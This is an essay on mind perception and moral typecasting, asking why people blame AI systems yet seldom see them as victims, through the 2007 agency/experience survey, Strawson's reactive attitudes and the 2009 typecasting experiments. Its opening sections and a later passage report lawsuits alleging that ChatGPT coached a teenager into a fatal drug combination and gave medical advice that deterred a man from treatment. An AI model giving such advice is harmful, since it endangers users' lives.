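# Why people blame AI systems but seldom see them as victims: mind perception and moral typecasting

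## Two questions people ask about a machine: can it do wrong, and can it be wronged?

Mind perception is the judgement that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. People make this judgement about infants, dogs and colleagues, and now about chatbots. Since a 2007 survey, psychologists have sorted these capacities into two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, remember, communicate and control oneself. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure, fear and hunger. A chatbot that books a holiday and remembers last week's conversation appears to have a good deal of agency but shows little sign of experience. Because of this imbalance, people may find it easy to blame a machine and hard to feel sorry for one.

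Two disputes from 2026 involve a chatbot, one as the alleged wrongdoer and the other as the alleged victim. In May, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the death of their 19-year-old son, Sam Nelson. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), they allege that the chatbot encouraged him to take the prescription drug Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, and that the two drugs together with alcohol killed him. They also allege that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs, but that an updated model began coaching him in 2024. In a statement printed in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), his mother said, "If ChatGPT had been a person, it would be behind bars today."

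In October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added a rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the company's own models, which are called Claude. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, reported that Anthropic meant the rule for extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, and that it exempted ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. The company called itself "highly uncertain" about Claude's moral status, but some commentators were certain that a chatbot can't be wronged. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* equated swearing at Claude with swearing at a broken toaster, and Verona (2026), in *Anthropic Wants You To Stop Being Mean to Their AI Chatbots*, quoted the lawyer Barry Scannell: "you can't be cruel to numbers and maths".

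Both questions can arise about the same product. Replika is an app that gives users an artificial companion to talk to. Fortune (2022) reported on users who berated their Replikas. Zhang (2024) and five co-authors read 35,390 conversation excerpts that users had posted to a Replika forum and classified the chatbot's harmful behavior in them, including verbal abuse and harassment.

### Moral agents and moral patients

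A moral agent can do right or wrong, and so can deserve praise or blame. A moral patient is something that others can treat rightly or wrongly, and so can be a victim or beneficiary. Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, describe moral patients as those society has responsibilities towards, and whose interests limit what others may do to them. Most adults are both agents and patients. A newborn is only a patient, because people can wrong it but don't hold it responsible for what it does. Philosophers argue about which things really are agents or patients. Psychologists of moral judgement study which things people perceive as agents or patients, and those perceptions can be mistaken.

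The psychologist Kurt Gray, who worked on the 2007 survey, connects these roles with agency and experience in Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?*. When people perceive agency in someone, they believe that the person can tell right from wrong and that they may punish the person for doing wrong. Gray points to the law, where a defence of insanity or reduced capacity amounts to a claim that the accused had too little agency. Moral worth depends in a similar way on perceived experience. If relatives think a man in a persistent vegetative state still has feelings, switching off his life support feels wrong to them, but it troubles them less if they see only firing neurons.

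The first connection, between agency and blame, is partly true by definition. Both Harvard University and Lima and colleagues list morality among the capacities that make up agency, along with planning and self-control, so things that score high on agency can be expected to look blameworthy too. A more informative claim is that planning, memory and self-control lead people to hold a thing responsible even when morality is left out of the list. This version matters more for machines, because few people doubt that a chatbot can produce a plan.

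People can condemn cruelty to a chatbot without seeing it as a victim. Fortune stated that Replika's chatbots feel no pain, and in the same passage reported a consensus on Reddit that berating them was inappropriate. These positions are compatible. Lima and colleagues review several philosophers who would protect robots for the sake of humans, because cruelty to a lifelike machine might lead to cruelty to people or damage the abuser's character. On this view, the abuser does wrong without wronging the machine. If researchers ask only whether it is wrong to insult a chatbot, they will therefore count some people as sympathetic to machines who have no sympathy for them.

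### The participant stance and the objective stance

In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963) described what it is like to treat someone as a moral agent in practice, rather than just classify them as one. Philosophers at the time were arguing over whether praise and blame could be justified if determinism was true, which is roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything anyone does. One camp defended punishment and condemnation because they steer behaviour in useful directions. The other camp answered that usefulness was the wrong sort of reason, and that to deserve blame a person needs a freedom that determinism rules out.

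Punishing and condemning allow a certain detachment from the person concerned. Strawson proposed to look first at what people feel when they deal directly with each other, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, love and hurt feelings. Philosophers now call these feelings the reactive attitudes. They are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people show. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I would resent him only in the second case.

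Two kinds of excuse show how these attitudes work. The first, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", excuses the act. The injured person drops the resentment on this occasion but still demands decent regard from the other person. The second, such as "He's only a child", excuses the person. It invites everyone to give up that demand, temporarily or permanently, and to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude. People who take this attitude think about how to manage, treat or train the person, or guard against him. They may feel fear, repulsion, pity or even some kinds of love, but they cannot feel resentment, gratitude or anger, which belong to the opposite attitude, the participant one. They can fight or negotiate with someone they view wholly objectively, but they can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

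The two stances are opposed, but one person can hold something of both at once. Even without an excuse to prompt it, people adopt the objective stance towards normal adults to escape the strain of being involved, to help with policy or out of curiosity, though Strawson doubted that anyone could keep it up for long.

All of this was about human beings, toward whom people normally take the participant stance, so it is the objective stance that needs some explaining. Toward machines, people normally take the objective stance. They handle a lawnmower without thinking about its intentions, so a theory has to explain why anyone would ever take the participant stance toward a chatbot.

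The Nelson case has traces of both. In her statement, his mother says ChatGPT ignored the growing risk to her son, which is how people talk about a person who failed to show him regard. She makes the same accusation in her sentence about prison, although its opening "if" concedes that ChatGPT is not a person. The legal claims mostly treat ChatGPT as a product. Bloomberg Law lists defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and the family want a court to make OpenAI pause its healthcare products. OpenAI replied that the version involved is no longer available and that it has continued to improve how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations. Replacing and retraining a system are about as objective as a response can be. But lawsuits are poor evidence of what anyone feels, since a court cannot collect damages from a chatbot and the plaintiffs had to sue the company in any case. Even so,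 in their complaint they accuse ChatGPT itself of practising medicine without a licence, a charge normally made against a human being.

Insults are just as hard to interpret. According to a report covered in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026), a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. Some of them may have sincerely blamed the chatbot for letting them down, while others may have been venting as they would at a faulty appliance, and the swearing sounds the same in both cases.

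### Which attitudes go with which role

Strawson sorted the reactive attitudes by who feels them. People feel resentment when they are wronged, indignation when someone else is wronged, and guilt or remorse when they hold themselves to the regard they demand of others. For the question about machines, it helps to sort by whether the machine is the wrongdoer or the victim, and to add sympathy, which is not a reactive attitude.

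| Attitude | Who feels it | How the machine must look to that person |
|---|---|---|
| Resentment | the person it harmed | an agent that showed ill will or disregard |
| Indignation | an onlooker | an agent that showed someone else ill will or disregard |
| Gratitude | the person it helped | an agent that meant well |
| Sympathy | an onlooker | a patient that is suffering |
| Guilt | the person who harmed it | a patient with a claim to better treatment |

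A second lawsuit illustrates the top row. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He says ChatGPT's medical advice put him off seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, which he survived. Bitterness towards ChatGPT itself would be resentment if Winters felt it, and indignation if a stranger felt it after reading about him.

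Guilt differs from the other entries in the table because its object is the guilty person, and the machine is involved only as the one harmed. A user who feels guilty towards a chatbot after tormenting it for an evening has accepted that it had some claim on them, but a user who is only ashamed of acting like a bully may not have.

People can feel sympathy without taking the participant stance. The objective attitude can include pity, which is why people can pity an animal they would never argue with. So nothing about these attitudes requires people to sympathize less with a machine when they blame it more. In principle, they could do both or neither. If people do blame machines but withhold sympathy, the explanation must lie in how they perceive machines, or in some further rule about how they assign the roles of wrongdoer and victim.

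### Judging fault, feeling angry, wanting to punish

"People blame AI" can mean at least three things: that people judge an AI to be at fault or responsible, that they feel angry at it, or that they want it punished. Studies often merge these. The first is a blame judgement, which a participant might give as a rating from one to seven.

A juror in the Nelson case could assign most of the fault to ChatGPT's advice and feel nothing towards ChatGPT. A grieving friend could be furious with the chatbot but judge that the whole fault lies with OpenAI. An official could want the model withdrawn purely as a warning to other companies, which is the detached reasoning of the first camp in the determinism debate. Strawson gives a reason to expect blame, anger and punishment to occur separately, since people can condemn and punish without the emotion that resentment involves.

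Blame and punishment are also ambiguous when the target is a machine. People can blame the brakes for a crash and mean only that the brakes were the part that failed. A participant who rates an AI system six out of seven for blame may mean the same thing, in which case the rating is not evidence that the participant sees the system as a moral agent. Similarly, a participant who ticks "it should be shut down" might want retribution or the equivalent of a product recall, and the researcher can't tell which from that answer.

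### From perceived mind to blame without sympathy

Put together, these distinctions give an argument about how people will treat machines:

1. People see machines as having more agency than experience.
2. The more agency people see in something, the more readily they treat it as a moral agent and blame it for harm.
3. The more experience they see in it, the more readily they treat it as a moral patient, feel sympathy when it is hurt, and feel guilty if they did the hurting.
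4. So machines will draw blame when they do harm, and little sympathy or guilt when others harm them.

The theory of moral typecasting adds a stronger claim, that seeing something as a moral agent in itself makes it harder to see as a moral patient. The argument above doesn't depend on this claim. People will have little sympathy for a machine if they don't think it can feel, whether or not it has done anything wrong, so finding little sympathy for machines in an experiment doesn't by itself show that typecasting is the cause.

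The argument can fail at several points. People may rate a chatbot's agency above its experience but still think it has too little agency to be held responsible, and blame the company instead. They may also sympathize with a machine that acts as if it is in pain, even if they would say it feels nothing. The A.V. Club mocked Anthropic's rule, along with people in the technology industry who had become squeamish when a computer kept printing the word "Ow".

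Strawson's account suggests a subtler difficulty, because he held that people tend to suspend resentment towards anyone they see as impervious to guilt and remorse. Anyone who thinks a machine feels nothing must also think it feels no guilt, so on this account they should gradually stop resenting it and start managing it. People who see a machine as having little experience would then lose their anger at it as well as their sympathy for it. They would still blame it, but only by rating it at fault and perhaps wanting it switched off. This is a good reason to measure the three responses separately.

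This argument is about how people perceive machines, so it holds whether or not any machine has feelings. People could be wrong in either direction. They might resent a machine that is incapable of good or ill will, or laugh at the distress of one that is really suffering. Counting how many people blame machines also can't show whether blaming them makes sense.

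## The 2007 survey that placed a robot among other minds

The first three steps of this argument go back to a short article in *Science*, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Gray, Gray and Wegner noted that researchers had generally assumed that things differ only in how much mind they have. To test this, they ran an online survey in which people compared thirteen characters.

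Seven of the survey's 13 characters were living humans: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each came with a picture and a short description. Respondents read that Kismet belonged to a new class of "sociable" robots, which pick up social signals by sight and sound and respond with their gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling. Its description didn't mention planning or making decisions.

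Eighteen surveys each covered a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain. In the pain survey, respondents saw two characters at a time, say the frog and the robot, and marked on a five-point scale which was more capable of feeling pain. The 13 characters made 78 pairs. Six more surveys covered personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys, about 100 for each capacity or judgement. The number of people may be smaller, because anyone could take several surveys or repeat one. Most respondents were women, 78% were white and 70% were Christian.

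### From eighteen capacities to two

For each capacity, the researchers averaged a character's ratings over its 12 comparisons. This gave them a table with 13 rows, one per character, and 18 columns, one per capacity. They then used factor analysis, which replaces many columns with a few. If the characters rated high for hunger are also rated high for fear and pain, the three columns contain much the same information, and one score per character, called a factor, can replace them. A capacity's loading is its correlation with the factor. A loading close to 1 means that the capacity and the factor rank the characters in nearly the same order.

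Two factors were enough to reproduce 96% of the variation in the table. The researchers named the first one experience. It took in hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, agency, took in self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Some capacities belong clearly to one factor and others hardly do:

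| Capacity | Loading on experience | Loading on agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Thought | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Memory | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |

Gray and colleagues reported that experience accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for 8%, but averaging the squares of the published loadings gives about 48% for each. The reported shares therefore make agency look much less important than the loadings do. A step called rotation probably explains the difference. Factor analysis first extracts the score that accounts for as much variation as possible, then a second that accounts for most of what is left. Rotation redistributes the same total between two new scores so that each capacity is tied as closely as possible to one of them. The 88% therefore seems to belong to the first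 score before rotation, which is closer to a general amount of mind than to experience in particular.

### Where the robot came

On agency, Kismet scored between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl, according to the summary in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025). On experience, it scored level with the dead woman, or slightly below her according to the blog Econlib's reading of the published chart (2017). God was the only other character to score that low. Every living creature, including the fetus, scored at about the midpoint or higher.

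The imbalance between agency and experience appears in the data, but many later summaries overstate the robot's agency. Theriault and Young (2014), for example, cite the survey for the idea that people may see a robot as "capable of forming complex goals", which is more than the survey supports. Respondents only judged which of two characters was *more* capable of making plans and working toward a goal, so they could pick the robot over the frog while thinking that neither could plan much. The researchers also rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0 means last among the thirteen characters, and a middling score means somewhere in the middle of a list that includes a fetus and a corpse.

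The agency score may overstate respondents' opinion of Kismet. The rotation used here keeps the two factors uncorrelated, so the agency score leaves out whatever goes along with experience. Ratings for thought depend on both factors almost equally, so a character at the bottom for experience will tend to be rated poorly for thought, even if its agency score is respectable. Kismet scored above the chimpanzee on agency, but people didn't necessarily consider it the better thinker.

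Studies that ask people about a machine directly give a better idea of how much agency and experience they see in it. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012), who also worked on the 2007 survey, showed people recruited in subway stations and dining halls a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face and others saw only the wiring at the back. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the lifelike version 1.87 for agency and 1.71 for experience, and the mechanical version 2.00 and 1.30. Another group read about an ordinary but very powerful computer and rated it 1.83 and 1.03. Ratings for agency were higher than for experience in all three cases, but they were still near the bottom of the scale, and the difference was only 0.16 points when people saw Kaspar's face.

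One result in the same article doesn't fit well with the idea that machines are special in this respect. Gray and Wegner asked 28 people how well agency words and experience words described typical computers and typical humans. People rated humans far higher on both kinds of words, but they thought agency words fitted better than experience words for both humans and computers, by a similar margin. The sample is very small and the question slightly odd, but the result suggests that people see computers as falling about as far short of humans in agency as in experience.

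*Mind the Robot!* (Jacobs, Gazzaz and Kingstone, 2022) covered a wider range of machines, with participants rating 24 characters that included real robots and famous fictional ones. They rated robots as a group far below humans in both agency and experience, though ratings varied widely between robots. In Ladak and colleagues' own survey, participants also rated current AI systems low to moderate in agency. It is fair to describe the 2007 robot as having moderate agency and very little experience, but "high agency" isn't a fair summary of any of these results.

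### Who deserves punishment, and whom it hurts to harm

Two of the six personal judgements matter most here. One survey asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Another asked which character respondents would find it more painful to harm if they were forced to harm one.

| Judgement | Correlation with agency | Correlation with experience |
|---|---|---|
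| Deserves punishment | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Painful to harm | 0.26 | 0.85 |

This is the original evidence for steps 2 and 3 of the argument, and the pattern is very clear. Agency's link with punishment probably isn't due only to morality being one of the agency capacities, because memory and self-control load about as heavily on agency.

Each correlation is based on only thirteen data points. Even if the characters were a random sample of possible minds, the true value behind the 0.82 could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94, and the value behind the 0.22 anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. But the researchers picked the characters for variety, and a different set could have given different figures.

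The correlations also provide very little information about Kismet. A correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation in punishment scores unexplained, and a single unusual character could account for much of that. Adults presumably scored near the top for both agency and punishment, and the baby and the frog near the bottom. These differences could produce a strong correlation even if respondents thought that punishing a robot was absurd. And because every question was a comparison, respondents could have ranked the robot above the frog for punishment and still thought it deserved none.

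The figures also don't show whether a person who sees more agency in Kismet is more willing to punish it. The punishment and agency scores came from separate surveys, and no one had to answer both. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same people both questions, or vary how capable the robot appears and see whether their judgements change.

The question about harm was also about the respondent's own feelings, so it measured something closer to sympathy and guilt than to a judgment of whether the victim had been wronged. The survey introduced the dog as a "beloved" member of its family, and respondents may have hated the thought of hurting it partly because they liked it.

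None of the four correlations is negative, so they do not suggest that people find it harder to see a wrongdoer as a victim. That claim came two years later, with the experiments on moral typecasting.

### Two dimensions, or one, three or five?

Three Stanford psychologists, Weisman, Dweck and Markman, raised the most serious challenge to the two dimensions. In *Varieties of experience* (2016), they objected that 13 characters are too few for a factor analysis of 18 capacities, and that such a small table could hardly be expected to yield much more than one dimension. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017), they raised the deeper objection that respondents in 2007 compared characters on one capacity at a time. This is a good way to learn how people rank beings, but it never gets them to think about which capacities go together.

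So the Stanford group turned the task round. Each participant in their first study saw either a beetle or a humanoid robot and rated it on 40 capacities. Later studies repeated this, showed people both at once, and widened the range to 21 entities from a stapler to an adult. The same three groups of capacities appeared every time:

- **Body:** hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, but also free will.
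- **Heart:** guilt, pride and embarrassment, but also telling right from wrong and self-restraint.
- **Mind:** seeing, hearing and remembering, along with communicating, making choices and working toward a goal.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions. The first, affect, resembles experience. The other two divide the earlier agency factor into moral and mental regulation, which covers capacities such as having values, deliberating and planning, and reality interaction, which covers perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. He found five dimensions only when he asked people which capacities they would *want* a home or military robot to have. Affect then split into negative and positive feelings, and moral capacities separated from social ones. That result is useful for designing robots, but it isn't evidence about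 what people think robots already have.

When students rate about forty entities, from rocks to adult humans, on six to nine capacities, a single scale can account for 80% or more of the variance. This fits the 2007 survey better than it might seem to, since the first dimension in that data accounted for 88% of the variance before rotation. One scale describes most entities well because most things that can plan can also feel, and most things that can't feel can't plan either. The robot and God are the exceptions. A few exceptions affect the total less when the list includes many animals and objects, but these still matter to anyone interested in machines.

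The best defence of the two dimensions comes from the critics' own work. Weisman and colleagues repeated the 2007 survey with 248 people and got nearly the same two factors. They then ran it again with their own 40 capacities and still got two, so their earlier finding of three factors came from the task, not the longer list. People seem to use something like agency and experience when they compare beings, and something like body, heart and mind when they sort capacities. *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023) also found two dimensions, in a factor analysis of data from 181 participants. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge the rival models but keep the two dimensions because others have replicated them with robots and because they affect outcomes such as people's willingness to interact with a robot.

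The dispute changes the robot's profile for feeling only slightly. Participants in the Stanford studies gave the robot almost no capacity for hunger or pain, which is consistent with the 2007 survey. They credited it with seeing and sensing temperature, which are experiences of a kind but unlikely to evoke sympathy. They also rated it above zero on some social and emotional capacities, and above the beetle on a few of them.

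It changes more on the side of agency. Weisman and colleagues' participants were fairly willing to grant the robot memory and goals, but were reluctant to grant it free will or the ability to tell right from wrong. A single agency score averages these capacities and comes out as "moderate". Yet the capacities that people grant most readily to a machine seem least relevant to blame. We excuse people who can't tell right from wrong, but usually not people who have a poor memory for faces. If blame depends on the capacities in the heart group, people could be impressed by how well a machine plans and still not think it can be guilty of anything. Two experiments on the same machine could also produce different agency scores just because one used questions about planning and the other used questions about self-restraint.

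## The 2009 experiments on moral typecasting and what they predict for machines

In the 2007 survey, a character could score high on both agency and experience, as healthy adults did. Gray and Wegner (2009) argued in *Moral Typecasting* that the moral roles connected with these capacities conflict. The more people see someone as a moral agent, the less they see that person as a moral patient, and vice versa. All seven of their studies concerned human beings. If the rule also holds for machines, people should lose some of whatever sympathy they had for a chatbot when it gives deadly advice.

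### From a pair of roles to a trade-off

Gray and Wegner start from the premise that every right or wrong act needs one party who does it and another who undergoes it. A missing painting, for example, was stolen only if someone took it and someone else is worse off. This premise is the core of dyadic morality, the theory that people understand every moral event as an agent acting on a patient.

People condemn some acts that have no obvious victim, such as burning a flag in private or breaking a promise to someone who has since died. Gray and Wegner allow for this by counting potential patients as well as actual ones, and later versions of the theory add that people imagine whichever party is missing. *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm*, a 2024 review, calls this completing the dyad. But if "society" can serve as the victim, it is hard to think of any wrong that would count against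 the theory. Typecasting, however, requires only that people think of stealing, hurting and helping when they think of morality, and these acts do involve two parties.

The two roles are also asymmetric. If Anna robs Ben, he hasn't robbed her, so within a single act a person is normally either the agent or the patient. Gray and Wegner propose that people who see the robbery go on thinking of Anna as someone who does things to others and of Ben as someone to whom things happen. Anna should therefore seem less sensitive to pain and pleasure than before, and Ben should seem less blameworthy if he later does wrong. A stranger standing beside either of them should begin to look like the opposite type.

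The claim of moral typecasting depends on the experiments, because the structure of a moral act doesn't require people to see the one who acts as less able to suffer. A cook and a diner also have different roles in a meal, and people still assume that cooks get hungry.

It also seems to clash with the 2007 survey, whose two factors were uncorrelated. Gray and Wegner answer that uncorrelated factors can come apart but needn't be independent in every respect, and that the survey's axes can just as well be turned by 45 degrees. If a character scores *A* for agency and *E* for experience, its scores on the new axes are:

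- *M* = (*A* + *E*) / √2, which is roughly how much mind it has.
- *T* = (*A* − *E*) / √2, which is how far that mind leans towards agency and away from experience.

When two characters have the same *M*, one can have more agency only by having less experience. That is the trade-off that typecasting describes.

This makes typecasting compatible with the survey, but the survey gives it little support. Most of the raw ratings rose and fell together. The published loadings imply that ratings for planning and for pain correlated at about 0.8 across the 13 characters. Typecasting therefore can't be a rule about minds in general. It makes more sense as a rule about beings whose total amount of mind is already settled, such as two adult men. People haven't settled how much mind a machine has, so a description that makes a robot seem able to suffer may lead them to credit it with more mind overall,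 including more agency.

### Saints, villains and broken glass

Gray and Wegner recruited participants in places like dining halls, shopping centres and train stations. In the first study, 69 people read that Sam pushed a tray of glasses off a table and that a shard cut Roger's leg. Pictures showed each of them as either 5 or 25 years old. Participants held Sam less responsible when he was shown as a child, and thought the cut hurt Roger more when he was shown as a child. In the second study, 60 people read about either an ordinary man in his twenties or a man with a severe mental disability. They rated the disabled man as less responsible for both good and bad deeds (4.25 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale) and more capable of feeling pain and pleasure (5.83 against 4.28).

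Typecasting could explain both results, but so could two separate beliefs, one about how responsible children are and another about how easily they get hurt.

In Study 2, Gray and Wegner asked 38 participants about a wider range of people, using a list of 14 names or short descriptions. The list had three villains (Adolf Hitler, Osama bin Laden and the serial killer Ted Bundy), three moral heroes (Mother Teresa, the Dalai Lama and Martin Luther King Jr.), three likely victims, such as an orphan, and five others, such as Britney Spears and a network administrator. Participants imagined each person stepping barefoot on a piece of glass and circled one of a row of cartoon faces to show how much it would hurt.

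They also rated how much blame or praise each person deserved for their actions. Gray and Wegner scored moral agency as the distance from the middle of this scale, so extreme blame and extreme praise both counted as 3. The more blame or praise a person deserved, the less the glass seemed to hurt, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 14 targets. The correlation was about the same without the villains (−0.64) or without the heroes (−0.66). In a second version, where participants guessed how long each person could keep a hand in iced water, the correlation was −0.78.

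The heroes' ratings are more informative than the villains', because dislike could explain a low pain rating for Ted Bundy but not for the Dalai Lama. They could still reflect what people know about these particular heroes. The Dalai Lama is a monk who has meditated all his life, and King and Mother Teresa are famous for enduring hardship. Anyone who knows this could reasonably guess that they would bear a cut foot better than an orphan would, even without believing that moral agents in general are less sensitive to pain.

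In Study 7, participants imagined a drug called Salinex, whose only effect was a few minutes of pain or, for half the participants, a few minutes of pleasure. They divided three tablets between two people at a time, for every pairing of seven targets. They gave the most pain to Bundy, followed by the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa, then a teacher and a radiology technician, and finally an orphan and a rape victim. One participant explained of the Dalai Lama, "With all he's done, I figure he can take the pain." The order for pleasure was the reverse.

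The task encouraged this striking result. Three tablets don't divide evenly between two people, and the instructions reminded participants that some people may be more sensitive than others. Participants may also have chosen what they thought a saint would choose. Someone who believes Mother Teresa would insist on taking the extra tablet can give it to her while thinking it will hurt her as much as it would hurt anyone else.

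### Two ordinary men and a cup of coffee

To test for cause and effect, Gray and Wegner invented two men, Michael and Jeffrey, and changed one fact about Jeffrey at a time so that the men differed only in moral agency or sensitivity. Participants compared the men on a seven-point scale that ran from "definitely" one man to "definitely" the other, with "can't decide" in the middle.

In Study 3a, Michael was genetically more sensitive to pain and Jeffrey less so. They stole a car together, and participants held Jeffrey slightly more responsible. In Study 3b, both men walked out of a meeting in protest when a new chief executive scrapped their company's environmental policies, but Jeffrey went first. In Study 3c, they helped to bring in polluting policies, with Jeffrey in the lead. In Studies 3b and 3c, someone then spilled scalding coffee on both men, and participants thought it hurt Michael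 more.

Study 5 tested whether people keep seeing someone in the same moral role. In its scenario, Jeffrey hid cocaine in Michael's desk to beat him to a promotion, and Michael lost his job. In later, unrelated episodes, each man short-changed a waitress and each tripped and scraped his hands. Participants blamed Jeffrey more for short-changing the waitress and thought Michael's hands hurt more.

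| What set Jeffrey apart | Participants | Question | Average distance from "can't decide" (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive to pain | 78 | Who is more responsible for the theft? | 0.41 towards Jeffrey |
| Led a protest | 50 | Whom did the coffee hurt more? | 0.84 towards Michael |
| Led a polluting policy | 42 | Whom did the coffee hurt more? | 0.36 towards Michael |
| Framed Michael | 101 | Who is more to blame over the waitress? | 0.24 towards Jeffrey |
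| Framed Michael | 101 | Whose hands hurt more? | 0.27 towards Michael |

Gray and Wegner say they used the same scale in Study 5 as in Study 3, but they presumably reversed its ends, because otherwise both averages would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. The figures for Study 5 depend on this inference.

The effects run in both directions, as the theory requires, but they are small. After reading that Jeffrey had framed a colleague, the average participant moved about a quarter of a point from "can't decide" on whose hands hurt more. That shift is far too small to suggest that people couldn't see Jeffrey as someone who feels pain. It doesn't support describing the two roles as mutually exclusive, as *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* does and Gray and Wegner sometimes do.

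Gray and Wegner also explain that they often had people compare two targets because some effects were harder to detect otherwise. Most experiments on machines show each participant a single machine, so they could miss an effect of this size.

Study 6 tested whether people cast a bystander in the opposite role to the person beside him. Its 76 participants read about David, a science teacher on a train seized by terrorists. In some versions he was with a decorated Red Cross pilot, and in others with a frightened eleven-year-old on his way to an orphanage. Participants thought David less able to withstand torture when he was with the pilot, and more responsible for the passengers' eventual revolt when he was with the boy. Ordinary contrast could explain this, since most people seem less tough next to a war hero. If typecasting explains it, people should see a harmed user as more of a victim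 when they already regard the chatbot as a culprit.

### Why competence isn't enough

In all these studies, the stronger moral agent may also have seemed stronger in general. Jeffrey is a leader and Michael a follower, and people might expect a leader to be tougher about spilled coffee for reasons unrelated to morality. Gray and Wegner ran Studies 4a and 4b to separate moral agency from general strength. These two studies matter most for machines, because people readily call a machine capable but seldom call it good or evil.

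In the moral version of Study 4a, Jeffrey talked Michael into leaving a restaurant without paying. In the other version, he talked Michael into booking particular flights for a business trip. Participants rated Jeffrey as acting more intentionally than Michael, by nearly the same margin in both versions (5.51 and 5.30, where 4 is the midpoint and higher ratings favor Jeffrey). Then both men tripped and scraped their hands. After the unpaid meal, participants thought Michael felt more pain than Jeffrey (3.47 on average). After the flight booking, the average was 4.09, too close to the midpoint to count as a difference.

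Study 4b put power and the capacity for evil in different people. Michael was the head of a large software company who had worked his way up from the mail room. Jeffrey worked in a nursing home and was secretly a psychopath who loved hurting people and animals. One group of 30 rated Michael as more powerful, determined, daring and dominant, and Jeffrey as more capable of evil. A second group of 35 read that both men were out walking on a night when a murderer was on the loose, and guessed which was more likely to be the victim. They picked Michael, with an average rating of 2.77. If power and drive made people look less like victims, the group should have picked Jeffrey.

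Study 4a is the better of the two, because the same man does much the same thing in both versions and only the morality of the act changes. But the sample was small, with about 50 people reading each version. The two averages differed by 0.62 points, with a p-value of about 0.03 (the probability of a difference at least this large if there is really none). The result for the flights is also compatible with a shift of up to about 0.3 points towards Michael, which is close to what Study 3c found for a moral act. So competence may have some effect that the study was too small to detect.

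Study 4b is harder to interpret because being a likely murder victim is different from being someone whom others can wrong. A psychopath might spot another killer sooner or fight back harder, and a rich executive might be a more tempting target. Many people also believe that psychopaths feel less than others, so the description of Jeffrey may have lowered his perceived experience directly.

The competence measured in these studies also differs somewhat from agency in the 2007 survey. Study 4a measured how intentionally each man acted, and Study 4b measured how powerful and driven he was. Neither study measured memory, communication or self-control.

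With these reservations, the two studies suggest that typecasting can begin only once people think the machine itself has done something right or wrong. A route planner or chess program doesn't become a moral agent by becoming more capable, so typecasting gives people no reason to see it as less of a possible victim. Since people are reluctant to believe that robots can tell right from wrong, typecasting may never begin for many machines.

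### Replications, and victims who do good

There is little evidence that others have reproduced these findings. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one replication, which it marks as "successful". That replication was part of *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of participants each. People held an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult. The difference was 0.95 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.80 in the original study of Sam and Roger.

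The effect is large and precisely estimated, but hardly anyone would have doubted it. It concerns only responsibility, so it can't show that responsibility and sensitivity to pain trade off, let alone that one changes the other.

Other results in *Many Labs 2* give some reason for caution about the studies that nobody has repeated. An earlier experiment with 64 people had found that a manager seems more powerful when a longer line separates him from his team on an organisation chart. That effect was 0.55 standard deviations (p = 0.03), but it shrank to 0.03 when the experiment was repeated with 7,890 people. The pain results in Studies 3c, 4a and 5 come from samples of 42 to 103 people and have p-values between about 0.03 and 0.05, so they could easily shrink in a larger replication too. The statistical evidence from Studies 3a, 3b and 7 is stronger.

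Qinyu Xiao, supervised by Gilad Feldman at the University of Hong Kong, planned a more thorough, direct replication of the 2009 experiments. On a poster, *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, Xiao argued that the originals had too few participants, relied on single questions and hadn't fully tested whether good and bad acts have the same effect. In an abstract, *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*, Xiao left blanks for the sample size and results because data collection was to begin only after a journal had provisionally accepted the plan. Xiao moved to Vienna in 2022, and the six publications listed on the University of Vienna's page *Qinyu Xiao, B.A. M.Phil* don't include the replication.

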